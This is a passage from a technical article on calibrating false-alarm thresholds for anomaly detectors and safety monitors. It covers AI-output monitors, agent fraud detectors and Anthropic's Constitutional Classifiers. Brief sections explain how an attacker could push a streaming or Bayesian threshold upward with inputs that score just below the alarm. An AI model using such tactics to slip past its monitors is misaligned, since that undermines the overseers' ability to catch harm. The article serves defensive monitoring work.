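Calculating the threshold from γ = 0 treats the estimate as certain. In a Bayesian approach, the operator gives γ and σ a prior distribution and updates it with the excesses to get a posterior. For a given threshold, each pair of values implies a false-alarm rate. The operator averages these rates, weighting each by the posterior probability of its pair, and raises the threshold until the average meets the target.

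Suppose that in the example the posterior for γ is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and σ is known. At a threshold of 5.8, the average false-alarm rate is about 2.2 in 100,000, because the heavier tails add more false alarms than the lighter ones remove. The threshold must be about 6.4 to meet the target on average, and about 8.1 to give a 95% probability that the true rate is within the target. The figures of 19 and 59 safe units for a 5% budget differ for the same reason.

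The operator can use knowledge of how the score works to set the prior. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) proves that, under weak conditions, a score's tail has a γ of zero or more if the score is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a model of normal behaviour. For such a score, the operator could rule out every threshold below 5.8 in the example's last row, but this would be wrong for a score with a ceiling.

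Some Bayesian methods that use extreme values skip this averaging. In *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory*, Guggilam, Zaidi and colleagues (2019) fit a generalised Pareto tail but put no prior on its shape. They calculate a posterior probability that each record is anomalous, which avoids a single fixed cut-off on the score. The operator has to supply an expected share of anomalies and still needs the cost rule to turn the probability into an alarm.

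### A test on drift data

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) applies peaks over threshold in a monitor that grew out of work on a six-legged walking robot. The monitor models normal data as a mixture of bell curves, each representing an operating regime. It gives a reading a higher score the less probable that reading is under the mixture. Asadi set thresholds on these scores for seven public data sets, then measured false alarms on normal readings held out from training.

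| Data set | Measurements per reading | False alarms, 1% target | False alarms, 0.1% target | Detection, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

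The first five thresholds gave false-alarm rates close to the 1% target, and at the 0.1% target none exceeded 1.6 times the target rate. On Optdigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, the false-alarm rate was 12 times the 0.1% target. Asadi blames the difficulty of fitting a mixture to so many measurements. Another likely cause is that the thresholds came from the training data's scores, and a model tends to score its training data as more normal than new data. Raghav's per-episode threshold went wrong in a similar way. The Pendigits threshold, like the AgentDojo threshold for a 5% budget, caught almost nothing.

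None of these tests extrapolated beyond the recorded readings. Even the smallest training sets had about 3,000 normal readings, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 leaves about three of them above the threshold. Asadi says the method could in principle reach rates below one divided by the number of readings, but that the experiments don't test this. The results therefore support using the curve to smooth a threshold within the range of the recorded readings, but not using it to set a threshold at 1 in 100,000. Testing that threshold directly would require almost 300,000 new safe units with no alarms.

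Asadi's monitor also calculates a drift statistic, the share of readings in a recent window that lie far from every regime. This statistic does not use peaks over threshold. Asadi reports how well it separates contaminated windows from clean ones, but an operator who wants a drift alarm still has to choose the share that triggers it.

### When the assumptions fail

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, call a threshold from this method "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They say validation should account for the choice of cut-off, the fit, uncertain parameters, dependence between readings, and changes after calibration. All of these can be problems with AI systems.

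SPOT assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same, but a new model version can change it suddenly. In the example with γ = 0, an update that raised every safe score by 0.5 would multiply the false-alarm rate at 5.8 by 2.7. Siffer and colleagues' variant, DSPOT, subtracts a moving average of recent normal values, so it can follow a gradual change in level but not necessarily a change in the tail. On magnetic-field data from a satellite, the upward peaks subsided after about 8,000 minutes, yet the upper threshold stayed high because DSPOT kept all the earlier peaks in its fit. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, which leaves fewer excesses to fit.

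Mixtures of tasks cause a different problem. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which applies the theory to document search, points out that a tail containing two populations departs from the generalised Pareto family. With a high enough cut-off, one population may dominate and the theorem may apply again, but the record might not contain scores that high. For example, a harmless type of task that makes up one unit in 20,000 and always scores above 5.8 would alone cause five false alarms per 100,000 units. A record of 10,000 units has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, in which case no analysis of the recorded scores could reveal the problem.

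The mix of tasks can also change without any new type of task appearing. Asadi simulated this by drawing more readings from the common regimes and fewer from the rare ones. On the three data sets where this was a clean test, the drift statistic performed at or below chance, because every reading still belonged to a known regime. Methods that compare whole distributions detected the change, though they couldn't explain it.

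An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, so the theorem can't predict how high an attack will score. An attacker who can submit inputs to SPOT could also move the threshold. Suppose γ is fixed at 0 in the example and the attacker submits 20 inputs that score 5.5. None of them raises an alarm, but SPOT adds all 20 to the excesses, which raises the threshold from 5.8 to about 7.9. A frozen threshold avoids this attack but can't adapt to legitimate changes. As a compromise, SPOT could compute new thresholds, and a person could examine the new excesses before each new threshold takes effect.

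Finally, high scores from one agent tend to come in clusters, as Raghav's flags did. Li, Xie and Song (2016), in *Data-Driven Threshold Machine*, measure this with the extremal index, which is roughly one divided by the average cluster size. They estimated it as 1.000 for independent scores and 0.246 for a simulated sequence with a correlation of 0.98 between neighbouring scores, where high scores came in groups of about four. If the 200 excesses in the example clustered like that, they would give roughly as much information about γ as 50 independent ones. The interval for γ would be twice as wide, and the thresholds for 1 in 100,000 would range from 3.6 to 15.

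Li and colleagues correct for clustering when they set a threshold for the highest score in a whole sequence. They resample the scores to break up the clusters, fit the tail, and then estimate the extremal index from the gaps between high scores in the original order. This requires that the score distribution doesn't change over time and that the dependence between scores fades as they get further apart. The dependence may not fade for an agent with persistent memory, because a document it reads on Monday could still raise its scores on Friday. Keeping only each task's highest score removes the dependence within tasks. But if each task has 20 steps, the 10,000 scores become 500, and a cut-off at the 98th percentile leaves ten excesses to fit.

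## A false-alarm budget for language-model output

Keeping only the highest score from each task removes the dependence between scores within a task. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tested effectively does this. It raises an alarm at the first score above the threshold, so a sequence triggers an alarm if and only if its highest score is above the threshold. A sequence can be a conversation scored after every message, a solution scored after every step, or a reply scored after every token.

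The false-alarm rate therefore applies to whole sequences. The operator doesn't have to calculate it from a per-check rate, because the calibration sequences go through the same repeated checks as the real ones. The calibration sequences need to be about as long as the real ones, since a longer sequence has more chances to cross the threshold.

### Two rules for meeting a budget

Schirmer and colleagues use two rules to find the lowest threshold that meets a false-alarm budget, ε. The rules differ in what "meets" means.

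The first rule is conformal risk control. Suppose the calibration set has n safe sequences, and k of them would trigger an alarm at a given threshold. The rule accepts the threshold if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next sequence as if it would trigger an alarm. Even when k is zero, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), the chance that a new sequence scores higher than all n earlier ones. A 5% budget therefore requires at least 19 safe sequences, and a 1% budget requires at least 99. The same method can limit other losses that never increase as the threshold rises, such as the share of a harmless reply that a monitor withholds.

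This guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The second rule, like Gao's, accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is within the budget. At 95% confidence, it needs the same 59 safe sequences. It needs more data than the first rule because it has to keep the false-alarm rate within the budget for 95% of calibration sets, whereas under the first rule low rates from some sets can offset high rates from others.

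For a 5% budget, the two rules compare as follows. The last column uses the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, the one in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments.

| Safe sequences | Calibration alarms allowed, average rule | Chance that the true rate is above 5% | Calibration alarms allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | no threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 48% | 35 |

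Under the average rule, more data reduces how far the true false-alarm rate is likely to exceed the budget. With 19 sequences, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%, twice the budget. With 1,000, there is a 2% chance that it is above 6.5%. More data doesn't reduce the chance of exceeding the budget at all, because the rule also uses more of the budget.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is also stricter than necessary here. With 100 safe sequences, it allows no calibration alarms, while Gao's exact calculation would allow one. The bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, and that generality reduces detection somewhat when the loss is always either 0 or 1.

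### Tests on mathematics and harmful replies

In the first experiment, "unsafe" meant a wrong answer. Schirmer and colleagues had two models solve mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right and Mistral-7B got 26%. A verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step of a solution, and OpenAI's o3-mini labeled the solutions by comparing their final answers with the correct ones. At these success rates, collecting 19 correct solutions takes about 21 problems with Claude and 73 with Mistral.

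They compared the two threshold rules with e-valuator, a sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues. It trains a classifier for each step and keeps a running measure of how much more the scores resemble those of a wrong solution than those of a correct one. One version, e-valuator-anytime, raises an alarm when this measure reaches 1/ε. The other, e-valuator-PAC, sets the threshold using a separate set of correct solutions.

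Both threshold rules and e-valuator-PAC stayed within budget. E-valuator-anytime exceeded it on Mistral's solutions at budgets of 5% and 10%. It also had the highest detection rate at small budgets, but an operator could raise any monitor's detection rate by letting it exceed the false-alarm budget.

On average, the threshold rules raised an alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, and both versions of e-valuator did so much later. This comparison may slightly favor the threshold rules, because each monitor's delay is averaged only over the solutions it caught. Catching an additional, difficult case near the end therefore increases a monitor's average delay.

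The second experiment used harmful replies from two datasets. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its verifier was a small Qwen model trained to recognise harm token by token. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains longer conversations in which people tried to get a model to give harmful answers, and its verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Every monitor stayed within the false-alarm budget on both datasets. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm but below 80% on the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the verifiers.

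Replacing the verifier with a score that takes almost no compute gave even worse results. The score was the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any word or symbol in a step of its solution. At a false-alarm budget of about 30%, detection on Mistral's solutions fell from over 90% to around 50%.

### The budget is an input

These rules give no reason to prefer one value of ε over another. Schirmer and colleagues call it "user-specified" and test values from 5% to 50%. If the user specifies 50%, a monitor that interrupts half of all correct solutions still satisfies its guarantee.

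The same budget can also lead to very different shares of false alarms, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose a monitor uses the full 5% and catches 60% of wrong solutions, and each model solves 1,000 problems. Claude gets 900 right, so the monitor raises 45 false alarms and 60 real ones. Mistral gets only 260 right, so the monitor raises 13 false alarms and 444 real ones. This means 43% of the alarms for Claude are false, compared with 3% for Mistral.

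An operator could set a budget for misses instead. Schirmer and colleagues show that both rules can do this by calibrating on unsafe sequences and choosing the highest threshold that keeps misses within the budget. For a 5% miss budget, the average rule needs 19 unsafe sequences, which may be hard to find for a rare harm. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates safe sequences from unsafe ones.

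### What a budget costs in reviews

A small increase in the false-alarm rate can add a lot of work for the people who review the alarms. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, give the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and uses a classifier that catches 90% of the phishing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, analysts review about 500 legitimate emails a day. At 1.5%, they review about 750, but the classifier still catches the same 450 phishing emails. If each review took five minutes, the increase would add almost 21 hours of work a day.

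To avoid such overshoots, Bista and colleagues calibrated email classifiers with the average rule on 2,000 legitimate emails. They compared this with the common practice of picking a threshold on a validation set. For Claude Sonnet 4 and a 1% budget, the validation threshold had a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. The conformal threshold from the average rule lowered it to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

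Claude rated its suspicion on a scale of only 11 values, so there were few places to put a threshold. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% did not change the threshold, because the next value down would have flagged too many legitimate emails even for the larger budget.

GPT-4o gave ten distinct scores, and its threshold was the same at every false-alarm budget tested from 0.1% to 1%. It caught 56.4% of the unwanted emails, which Bista and colleagues considered too few to recommend it at a 1% budget. Averaging three randomised runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but tripled the number of model calls.

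Bista and colleagues also suggest a separate budget for each response. The system may automatically block up to 0.5% of legitimate emails, block or send to a specialist up to 1%, and apply an ordinary analyst review or something stricter to up to 10%. The strict limit on blocking makes sense, but 10% is a lot. With the team's 50,000 daily emails, it would allow 4,950 legitimate ones to receive at least an analyst review, about ten times the workload in the original example.

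### Several detectors, one budget

Systems often have more than one detector. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied fraud against AI agents that make payments, using synthetic traffic based on production records. Seven detectors, each fitted to a false-alarm budget of 10%, together produced a review rate of 47%. Independent detectors would have flagged 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%, of clean sessions. Some overlap between the false alarms lowered the combined rate, but it was still far above 10%.

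Srivastava and Paul therefore fitted one 10% budget to the combined score, and in three replications the system flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of clean sessions. They had less success with a 1% budget for blocking payments. The scores took only a few distinct values, so the only threshold strictly within 1% would have blocked nothing. They allowed an overshoot and reported rates of 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Gao's procedure would have abstained. Either response is defensible if the operator knows about it, but a customer who was promised 1% should be told that the rate reached 1.9%.

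The detection rate depended on the budget for reviews:

| Budget | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 69% |

Raising the false-alarm budget from 5% to 10% did not improve detection, but raising it from 10% to 20% improved it a lot. An operator who sees only the result at 10% would miss this.

Even so, none of these budgets would make human review of individual payments worthwhile. The median payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, so losing the median payment would be cheaper than reviewing it, even if fraud were certain. Running the detectors on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments.

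In their calculation, the break-even median payment is about $0.05. When the median is lower, they recommend that a person examine an agent once enough evidence has built up against it. Each alarm then concerns an agent rather than a payment, so the false-alarm budget must be set again.

### Refusals on production traffic

Chatbot companies face the same choice when a classifier can block an answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with weapons of mass destruction. Their name comes from the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. In the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers deliberately set the prototype's thresholds for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. They then expanded the harmless training examples and recalibrated the thresholds, among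 other changes. The figures since then are much lower:

| System | Refusals | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% of traffic | high |
| Improved version | about 1.74% of traffic | reduced |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| 2026 successor | 0.05% of harmless queries | about 1% |

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is probably real, but the percentage compares two different measurements. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 0.38% is an increase in refusals of about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the earlier paper, notes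 that this increase was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of the successor with classifier thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even when the overall rate is low, the rate for a particular group can be higher, as with the Slack tasks in AgentDojo.

A probe that reads Claude's activations, one of the classifiers that use less compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier models did, although all of them had the same overall false-alarm budget. A chemistry teacher could therefore see many more refusals than the average user.

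Much of the saving in computation comes from giving two stages different false-alarm budgets. In one version, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a stronger one, which decides whether to refuse. A 10% flag rate would be intolerable if each flag blocked an answer, but here a flag only triggers some extra computation. This design and other engineering changes cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with sending everything to a single strong classifier.

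OpenAI also uses smaller classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner examines, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how AI companies screen traffic. The stronger classifier never checks what the smaller one lets through, so the first threshold has to be low enough to catch nearly all harmful traffic. In the Claude system, the researchers set it to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal attack tests.

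### Reading a test at every step

All these thresholds need examples of safe operation. An operator without them could instead test a hypothesis, for example that the system's error rate is still acceptable, and repeat the test as data arrive. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation for a monitoring package, points out that these chances accumulate, just as they do when a monitor checks every step of a task. With one test a week on separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 93% within a year.

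An anytime-valid test keeps the total chance of a false alarm within a chosen level, α, no matter how often the operator looks. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets that the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality).

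For α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the gambler's money reaches 20 units. This threshold works because a gambler who always stopped at 20, and got there more than 5% of the time, would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible without favourable bets. The argument holds for any number of bets.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots and other control systems. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value, so a robot that starts in a state where B is 0.01 has at most a 1% chance.

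When engineers learn B from data, the condition that it doesn't rise on average may be false, or may become false when the robot's surroundings change. The monitor bets against that condition. Before each step it chooses a stake λ, and after the step it multiplies its money by

1 + λ × (change in B).

A steady rise in B makes the money grow quickly, while random ups and downs have little lasting effect. With the simplest choice, λ = 1/B, the money equals B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% at every step, the alarm sounds after 32 steps, when B is about 0.21. If B starts at 0.10, it has to reach 2 before the alarm sounds, and the robot may already have left the safe region. Cao and colleagues' adaptive strategy avoids this dependence on the starting value by basing the stake on recent changes in B, and it stops betting when B has mostly been falling.

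They tested both strategies in simulations of up to 400 steps with α = 5%. When the certificate was valid, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting position was 0.9% under the adaptive strategy and 4.8% under the simple one. They then added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The alarm rate rose above 5% for 82% of starting positions under the adaptive strategy, but for only 18% under the simple one. Both strategies had stayed within the false-alarm budget, so the guarantee on false alarms did not indicate how much they would differ in detection.

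The operator can also make the monitor more or less patient by changing the amount of money needed at different times. Cao and colleagues tried this on a robot arm under the control of a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. They ran it 180 times with faults such as rotated commands. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. With an alarm that locked the joints, the number depended on the setting:

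| Setting | Runs in which the arm left the workspace |
|---|---|
| Impatient: less money needed early | 19 |
| Standard: same amount throughout | 40 |
| Patient: more money needed early | 65 |

The impatient setting looks best here, but its guarantee is weaker. With the α of 10% used in this test, the bound on false alarms rises to about 27%. No fault-free run raised an alarm, so the actual rate may be far lower. Cao and colleagues chose this setting because leaving the workspace has bad consequences for a robot. Like the choice of ε, this is a judgement about consequences.

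Under this guarantee, an alarm is false only if it occurs while the certificate is valid, so an alarm can be correct even when the robot is safe. In the simulation with the added disturbance, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although the system never left its safe region. These alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, but an operator who stopped the system each time would have interrupted almost half of the runs unnecessarily.

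Ville's inequality also requires the bets to be fair when the hypothesis is true. Cao and colleagues' monitor can calculate B directly, but e-valuator-anytime has to use calibration data to estimate how likely each series of scores is for correct and for wrong solutions. If the estimates are off, the bets can be profitable even on correct solutions, and the limit of 1/ε no longer keeps false alarms within ε. This probably explains the excess false alarms on Mistral. E-valuator-PAC avoids the problem by calibrating the limit on correct solutions, which again requires safe examples.

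GLIDE's own monitor tests whether the average error rate since deployment has passed a limit that the user sets in advance, so a long good record delays the alarm. If a system had an error rate of 1% for a year and then 3%, its average wouldn't pass a limit of 2% for another year, and the alarm would come even later. GLIDE suggests averaging over recent batches only, so that the monitor reacts faster.

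Cao and colleagues' guarantee covers one episode at a time, because the monitor starts each one with one unit of money. At 5% per episode, a robot that runs 1,000 episodes a day could have up to 50 false alarms a day on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in those 1,000 episodes within 5%, the operator could divide that 5% equally among them, but the money would then have to reach 20,000 instead of 20 before the alarm sounded. If the money grew by 10% at every step, that would take 104 steps instead of 32. In the fastest failures that Cao and colleagues recorded, the robot arm had left its workspace after 35 to 39 steps.

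## A posterior over operating regimes

Cao and colleagues' monitor uses a betting test of a single hypothesis, that the certificate still holds, and it can need dozens of steps to reject it. An operator who can list in advance the conditions a system may meet can instead keep a running probability for each operating regime and move the threshold as those probabilities change. A delivery robot's monitor could then use a higher threshold on wet pavement than on dry, without anyone having to report the rain.

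The method has four steps:

1. List the regimes.
2. Give each regime a prior probability, and specify how the scores of safe and unsafe units are distributed in it.
3. As scores arrive, multiply each regime's probability by how likely the latest score was under that regime, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
4. Use the updated probabilities to calculate how likely the next unit is to be unsafe, given its score, and raise the alarm if this exceeds the limit set by the costs of the two errors.

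### Normal load and heavy load

Under normal load, the example monitor's safe scores average 0 and its unsafe scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A second regime, heavy load, raises the safe average to 1 and leaves the unsafe average at 3. As before, one task in 1,000 is unsafe, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. These two figures almost exactly cancel, so an alarm is worth raising at any score that a given unsafe task is more likely to produce than a given safe one.

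If the operator is certain that the load is normal, the threshold is halfway between 0 and 3, at 1.5. If the load is certainly heavy, it is halfway between 1 and 3, at 2.0. When the operator is unsure and gives heavy load a probability of w, the threshold t solves

e^(3t − 4.5) = (1 − w) + w × e^(t − 0.5).

The left side is how often unsafe tasks score t, and the right side is how often safe tasks do. Both are relative to how often safe tasks score t under normal load. At even odds, the answer is about 1.78.

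| Threshold | False alarms, normal load | False alarms, heavy load | Detection, either load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| 1.78 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 88.9% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

Knowing the regime reduces the expected loss only modestly here. If each miss counts as 1,000 false alarms, a threshold of 2.0 under normal load gives an expected loss 36% higher than the correct 1.5, and 1.5 under heavy load gives one 18% higher than the correct 2.0. The compromise of 1.78 raises the loss by only 11% under normal load and 4% under heavy load. If half the tasks came under each load, an operator who always knew the load would have an expected loss just under 6% lower than one who left the threshold at 1.78. Most of the loss comes from the overlap between safe and unsafe scores, which knowing the regime can't remove. Knowing the regime would help more if the regimes were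 further apart.

The posterior updates quickly. Each safe task with a score of s multiplies the odds of heavy load by e^(s − 0.5), so a score of 1.5 multiplies them by 2.7 and a score of −0.5 by 0.37. Starting from even odds, about nine typical tasks under heavy load bring the odds to 99 to 1. After ten tasks, the chance that normal load still has the higher posterior probability is about 6%. Setting a new threshold from the highest safe score would take 59 safe tasks under heavy load for a 5% budget at 95% confidence.

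The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bayesian operator already knows how scores behave under each load, and learning that also takes data. Fifty-nine safe scores would be enough to estimate a regime's average to within about 0.26, and the threshold to within 0.13, but only if the scores follow a bell curve with a known spread. The posterior saves data each time a known regime returns, but not the first time a regime appears.

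Loads also change, so the operator moves a little probability between the regimes before each update. With a 5% chance of a switch at every task, the rate that *ConfGuard* used for its machines, neither regime can have a probability above 95% when a new task arrives. The threshold therefore stays between about 1.53 and 1.98. If the load becomes heavy after a long normal period, heavy load becomes the more probable regime only after five tasks scoring 1. Until then, the threshold is too low and false alarms are more frequent.

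A high score can raise the next alarm threshold. Suppose the operator is as sure as possible that the load is normal, and an unsafe task scores 3. The alarm sounds, but the score also multiplies the odds of heavy load by about 11, because unsafe tasks are so rare that heavy load is the better explanation. The next threshold rises from 1.53 to 1.72, just when an attack may have begun. An attacker could also raise the threshold without setting off an alarm, by sending inputs that score 1.4. However, no sequence of scores can push this threshold above 2.0, whereas SPOT's streaming threshold has no such limit.

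### When the true regime is not on the list

The ceiling exists because the operator listed only two regimes. Suppose the system enters a third, in which safe scores average 2. Each typical score multiplies the odds of heavy load over normal load by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so after three tasks the posterior probability of heavy load is about 99%. The monitor then uses a threshold of 2.0 and flags half of all safe tasks, which the operator would at least notice.

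Suppose a software update lowers every score by 2 compared with normal load, so that safe tasks average −2 and unsafe ones average 1. The posterior puts almost all its probability on normal load, and the threshold falls to about 1.5 instead of the correct −0.5. False alarms nearly disappear, but the detection rate drops from 93% to 31%. The regime probabilities don't reveal the problem because they must add up to one, so the best-fitting regime on the list gets nearly all the probability even when it fits the data badly.

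The operator can detect conditions outside the listed regimes by also checking how well the most probable regime predicts recent scores. For example, under normal load the average of 50 safe scores should almost always lie within 0.3 of zero, so an average of −2, about 14 standard errors away, would indicate a poor fit. This check needs its own threshold, which has to come from a false-alarm budget or a record. The operator could also add a regime called "something else", but would then have to invent a score distribution for conditions that nobody has thought of.

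### Market regimes inferred by a language model

Step two requires a distribution of the evidence under every regime. For a monitor that reads emails, documents and tool outputs, nobody can write one down. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, has a language model supply the evidence instead. A person fixes the list of regimes beforehand, along with the probabilities of moving from one to another. At each step, the language model reads the new material and returns a probability q for each regime. The filter then calculates

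new probability ∝ predicted probability × q^η,

where the predicted probability is the previous one after allowing for a possible switch, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much to trust the language model. If two regimes start at even odds and the model favours one by 9 to 1, the new odds are 9 to 1 with η = 1, 3 to 1 with η = 0.5, and unchanged with η = 0.

The formula treats q as the likelihood of the evidence, but the language model returns a probability for the regime, which may already include an estimate of how common each regime is. Multiplying by the filter's prior would then count regime frequency twice. A low η reduces this double counting but does not remove it.

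Dixon tested the filter on daily prices of five US shares and one index fund from 2021 to 2025. The four regimes were Risk-on, Neutral, Risk-off and Crisis, each with a starting probability of 25%. Neutral was the most probable regime 84% of the time and Crisis 8% of the time, and the probability of Crisis never exceeded 54%. The probabilities of Risk-off and Crisis rose during the tariff turmoil of March and April 2025. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that when the filter gives Crisis a 50% probability, the market is in Crisis half the time.

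The paper also combines the filter's outputs into a risk measure, Belief-at-Risk, which multiplies the posterior's uncertainty, a term for how much the posterior has just changed, and the average loss in the worst 5% of recent days. Dixon intends it as a measure of model risk. As an alarm score for safety, it would have a serious flaw, because it falls to zero, its lowest possible value, whenever the filter is completely certain. This would happen even if the filter were certain of Crisis, or certain of the wrong regime when the true one is missing from the list.

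In a companion paper, Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, calls the danger of a bad list "state-space risk" and points out that better calibration can't eliminate it. If the list has a single regime for inflation, for example, the posterior can't distinguish inflation during a boom from inflation during a slump. The paper's own case study, which used five regimes and let a language model estimate their probabilities directly, may contain an example:

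| Regime | Average probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| AI Boom | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| Soft Landing | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| Inflation Shock | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% |

Dixon suggests that the probability assigned to Crisis also reflected several kinds of uncertainty that had no regime of their own, but a language model biased towards pessimistic forecasts would produce much the same table. The evidence is thin, because there were only 18 decision periods and the observed frequencies come from labels that Dixon assigned afterwards from market returns. The gap for Crisis isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, although the gaps for AI Boom and Soft Landing are.

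### From a belief to an alarm

Neither of Dixon's papers gives a numerical threshold at which a person should step in. Two papers on agents that decide when to ask for help show how to calculate one. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the agent hands a task to a human when its estimated chance of being right falls below one minus the ratio of the loss from escalating to the loss from an error. If an error is ten times as bad as escalating, the threshold is 90%.

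*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also allows for the possibility that the helper fails. A junior agent can pass its task to a senior agent that succeeds with probability q. Escalating costs γ, an error costs L and each remaining step costs κ. With T − t steps left, the junior should escalate when its belief that it will succeed falls below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

If the senior succeeds 95% of the time and escalating costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold at the last step is 85%. With ten steps left, each costing 1% as much as an error, the threshold rises to 95% because escalating also avoids their cost. The formula compares escalating now only with finishing the task alone, so it ignores the option of waiting one more step for better evidence.

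Both thresholds work as intended only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. For example, an agent that overstates its chances by five percentage points and escalates when its estimate is below 90% escalates only when its true chances are below 85%. A much smaller bias matters when the harm is severe and rare. The example monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. If it understated every probability by 0.1 percentage points, it would not raise an alarm until the true probability reached 0.2%. If Dixon's labels are right, the average probability of Crisis was 22 percentage points too high.

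### Risk states for data, hardware and models

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies the same idea to a system's own parts instead of its surroundings. It keeps a posterior over three hidden risk states, one each for the system's datasets, hardware and models. The priors come from ratings that assessors give each component before deployment. A dataset's rating might reflect where the data came from and how easily someone could have poisoned them. The monitor observes only what the system receives and does. The monitor converts each posterior into a risk rating between 0 and 1, and when a rating is too high, it can restrict a dataset, reduce computing power or switch to a safer model.

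The limit for each rating comes from a risk budget that someone assigns to the component. The threshold is therefore a governance decision, even though the rating is Bayesian, and the posterior determines only when the system has crossed it.

CENTRY also includes a check like the one that would expose a missing regime. It calculates the "surprise" of each interaction, the negative logarithm of the probability it had predicted for it. Banerjee and Raju warn that surprise doesn't measure risk, since it can be high for a harmless event and low for a harmful one.

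The paper supports the framework with theorems and an illustrative example. One theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that all three risks stay within budget over a whole period if the monitor estimates the chance of exceeding each budget accurately enough and its interventions keep those estimates low. The accuracy condition is demanding. If the total chance of failure over 100 time steps must stay within 5% and is split evenly, each component is allowed a chance of 1 in 6,000 at each step, including any error in the estimates. By the rule that Gao used for false alarms, confirming a rate of 1 in 6,000 at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 independent cases without a failure. Someone would also have to know the true component risks in those cases, which the paper describes as generally unobservable.

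The components can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a bad dataset and a bad model would produce the same odd behaviour. If the initial ratings give prior odds of 70 to 30 that the dataset is to blame, the posterior odds are still 70 to 30 after a million observations, because each observation is equally likely under both explanations. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source, and they propose a database of past cases in which experiments or audits established the cause.

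### A minimum of evidence for stored rules

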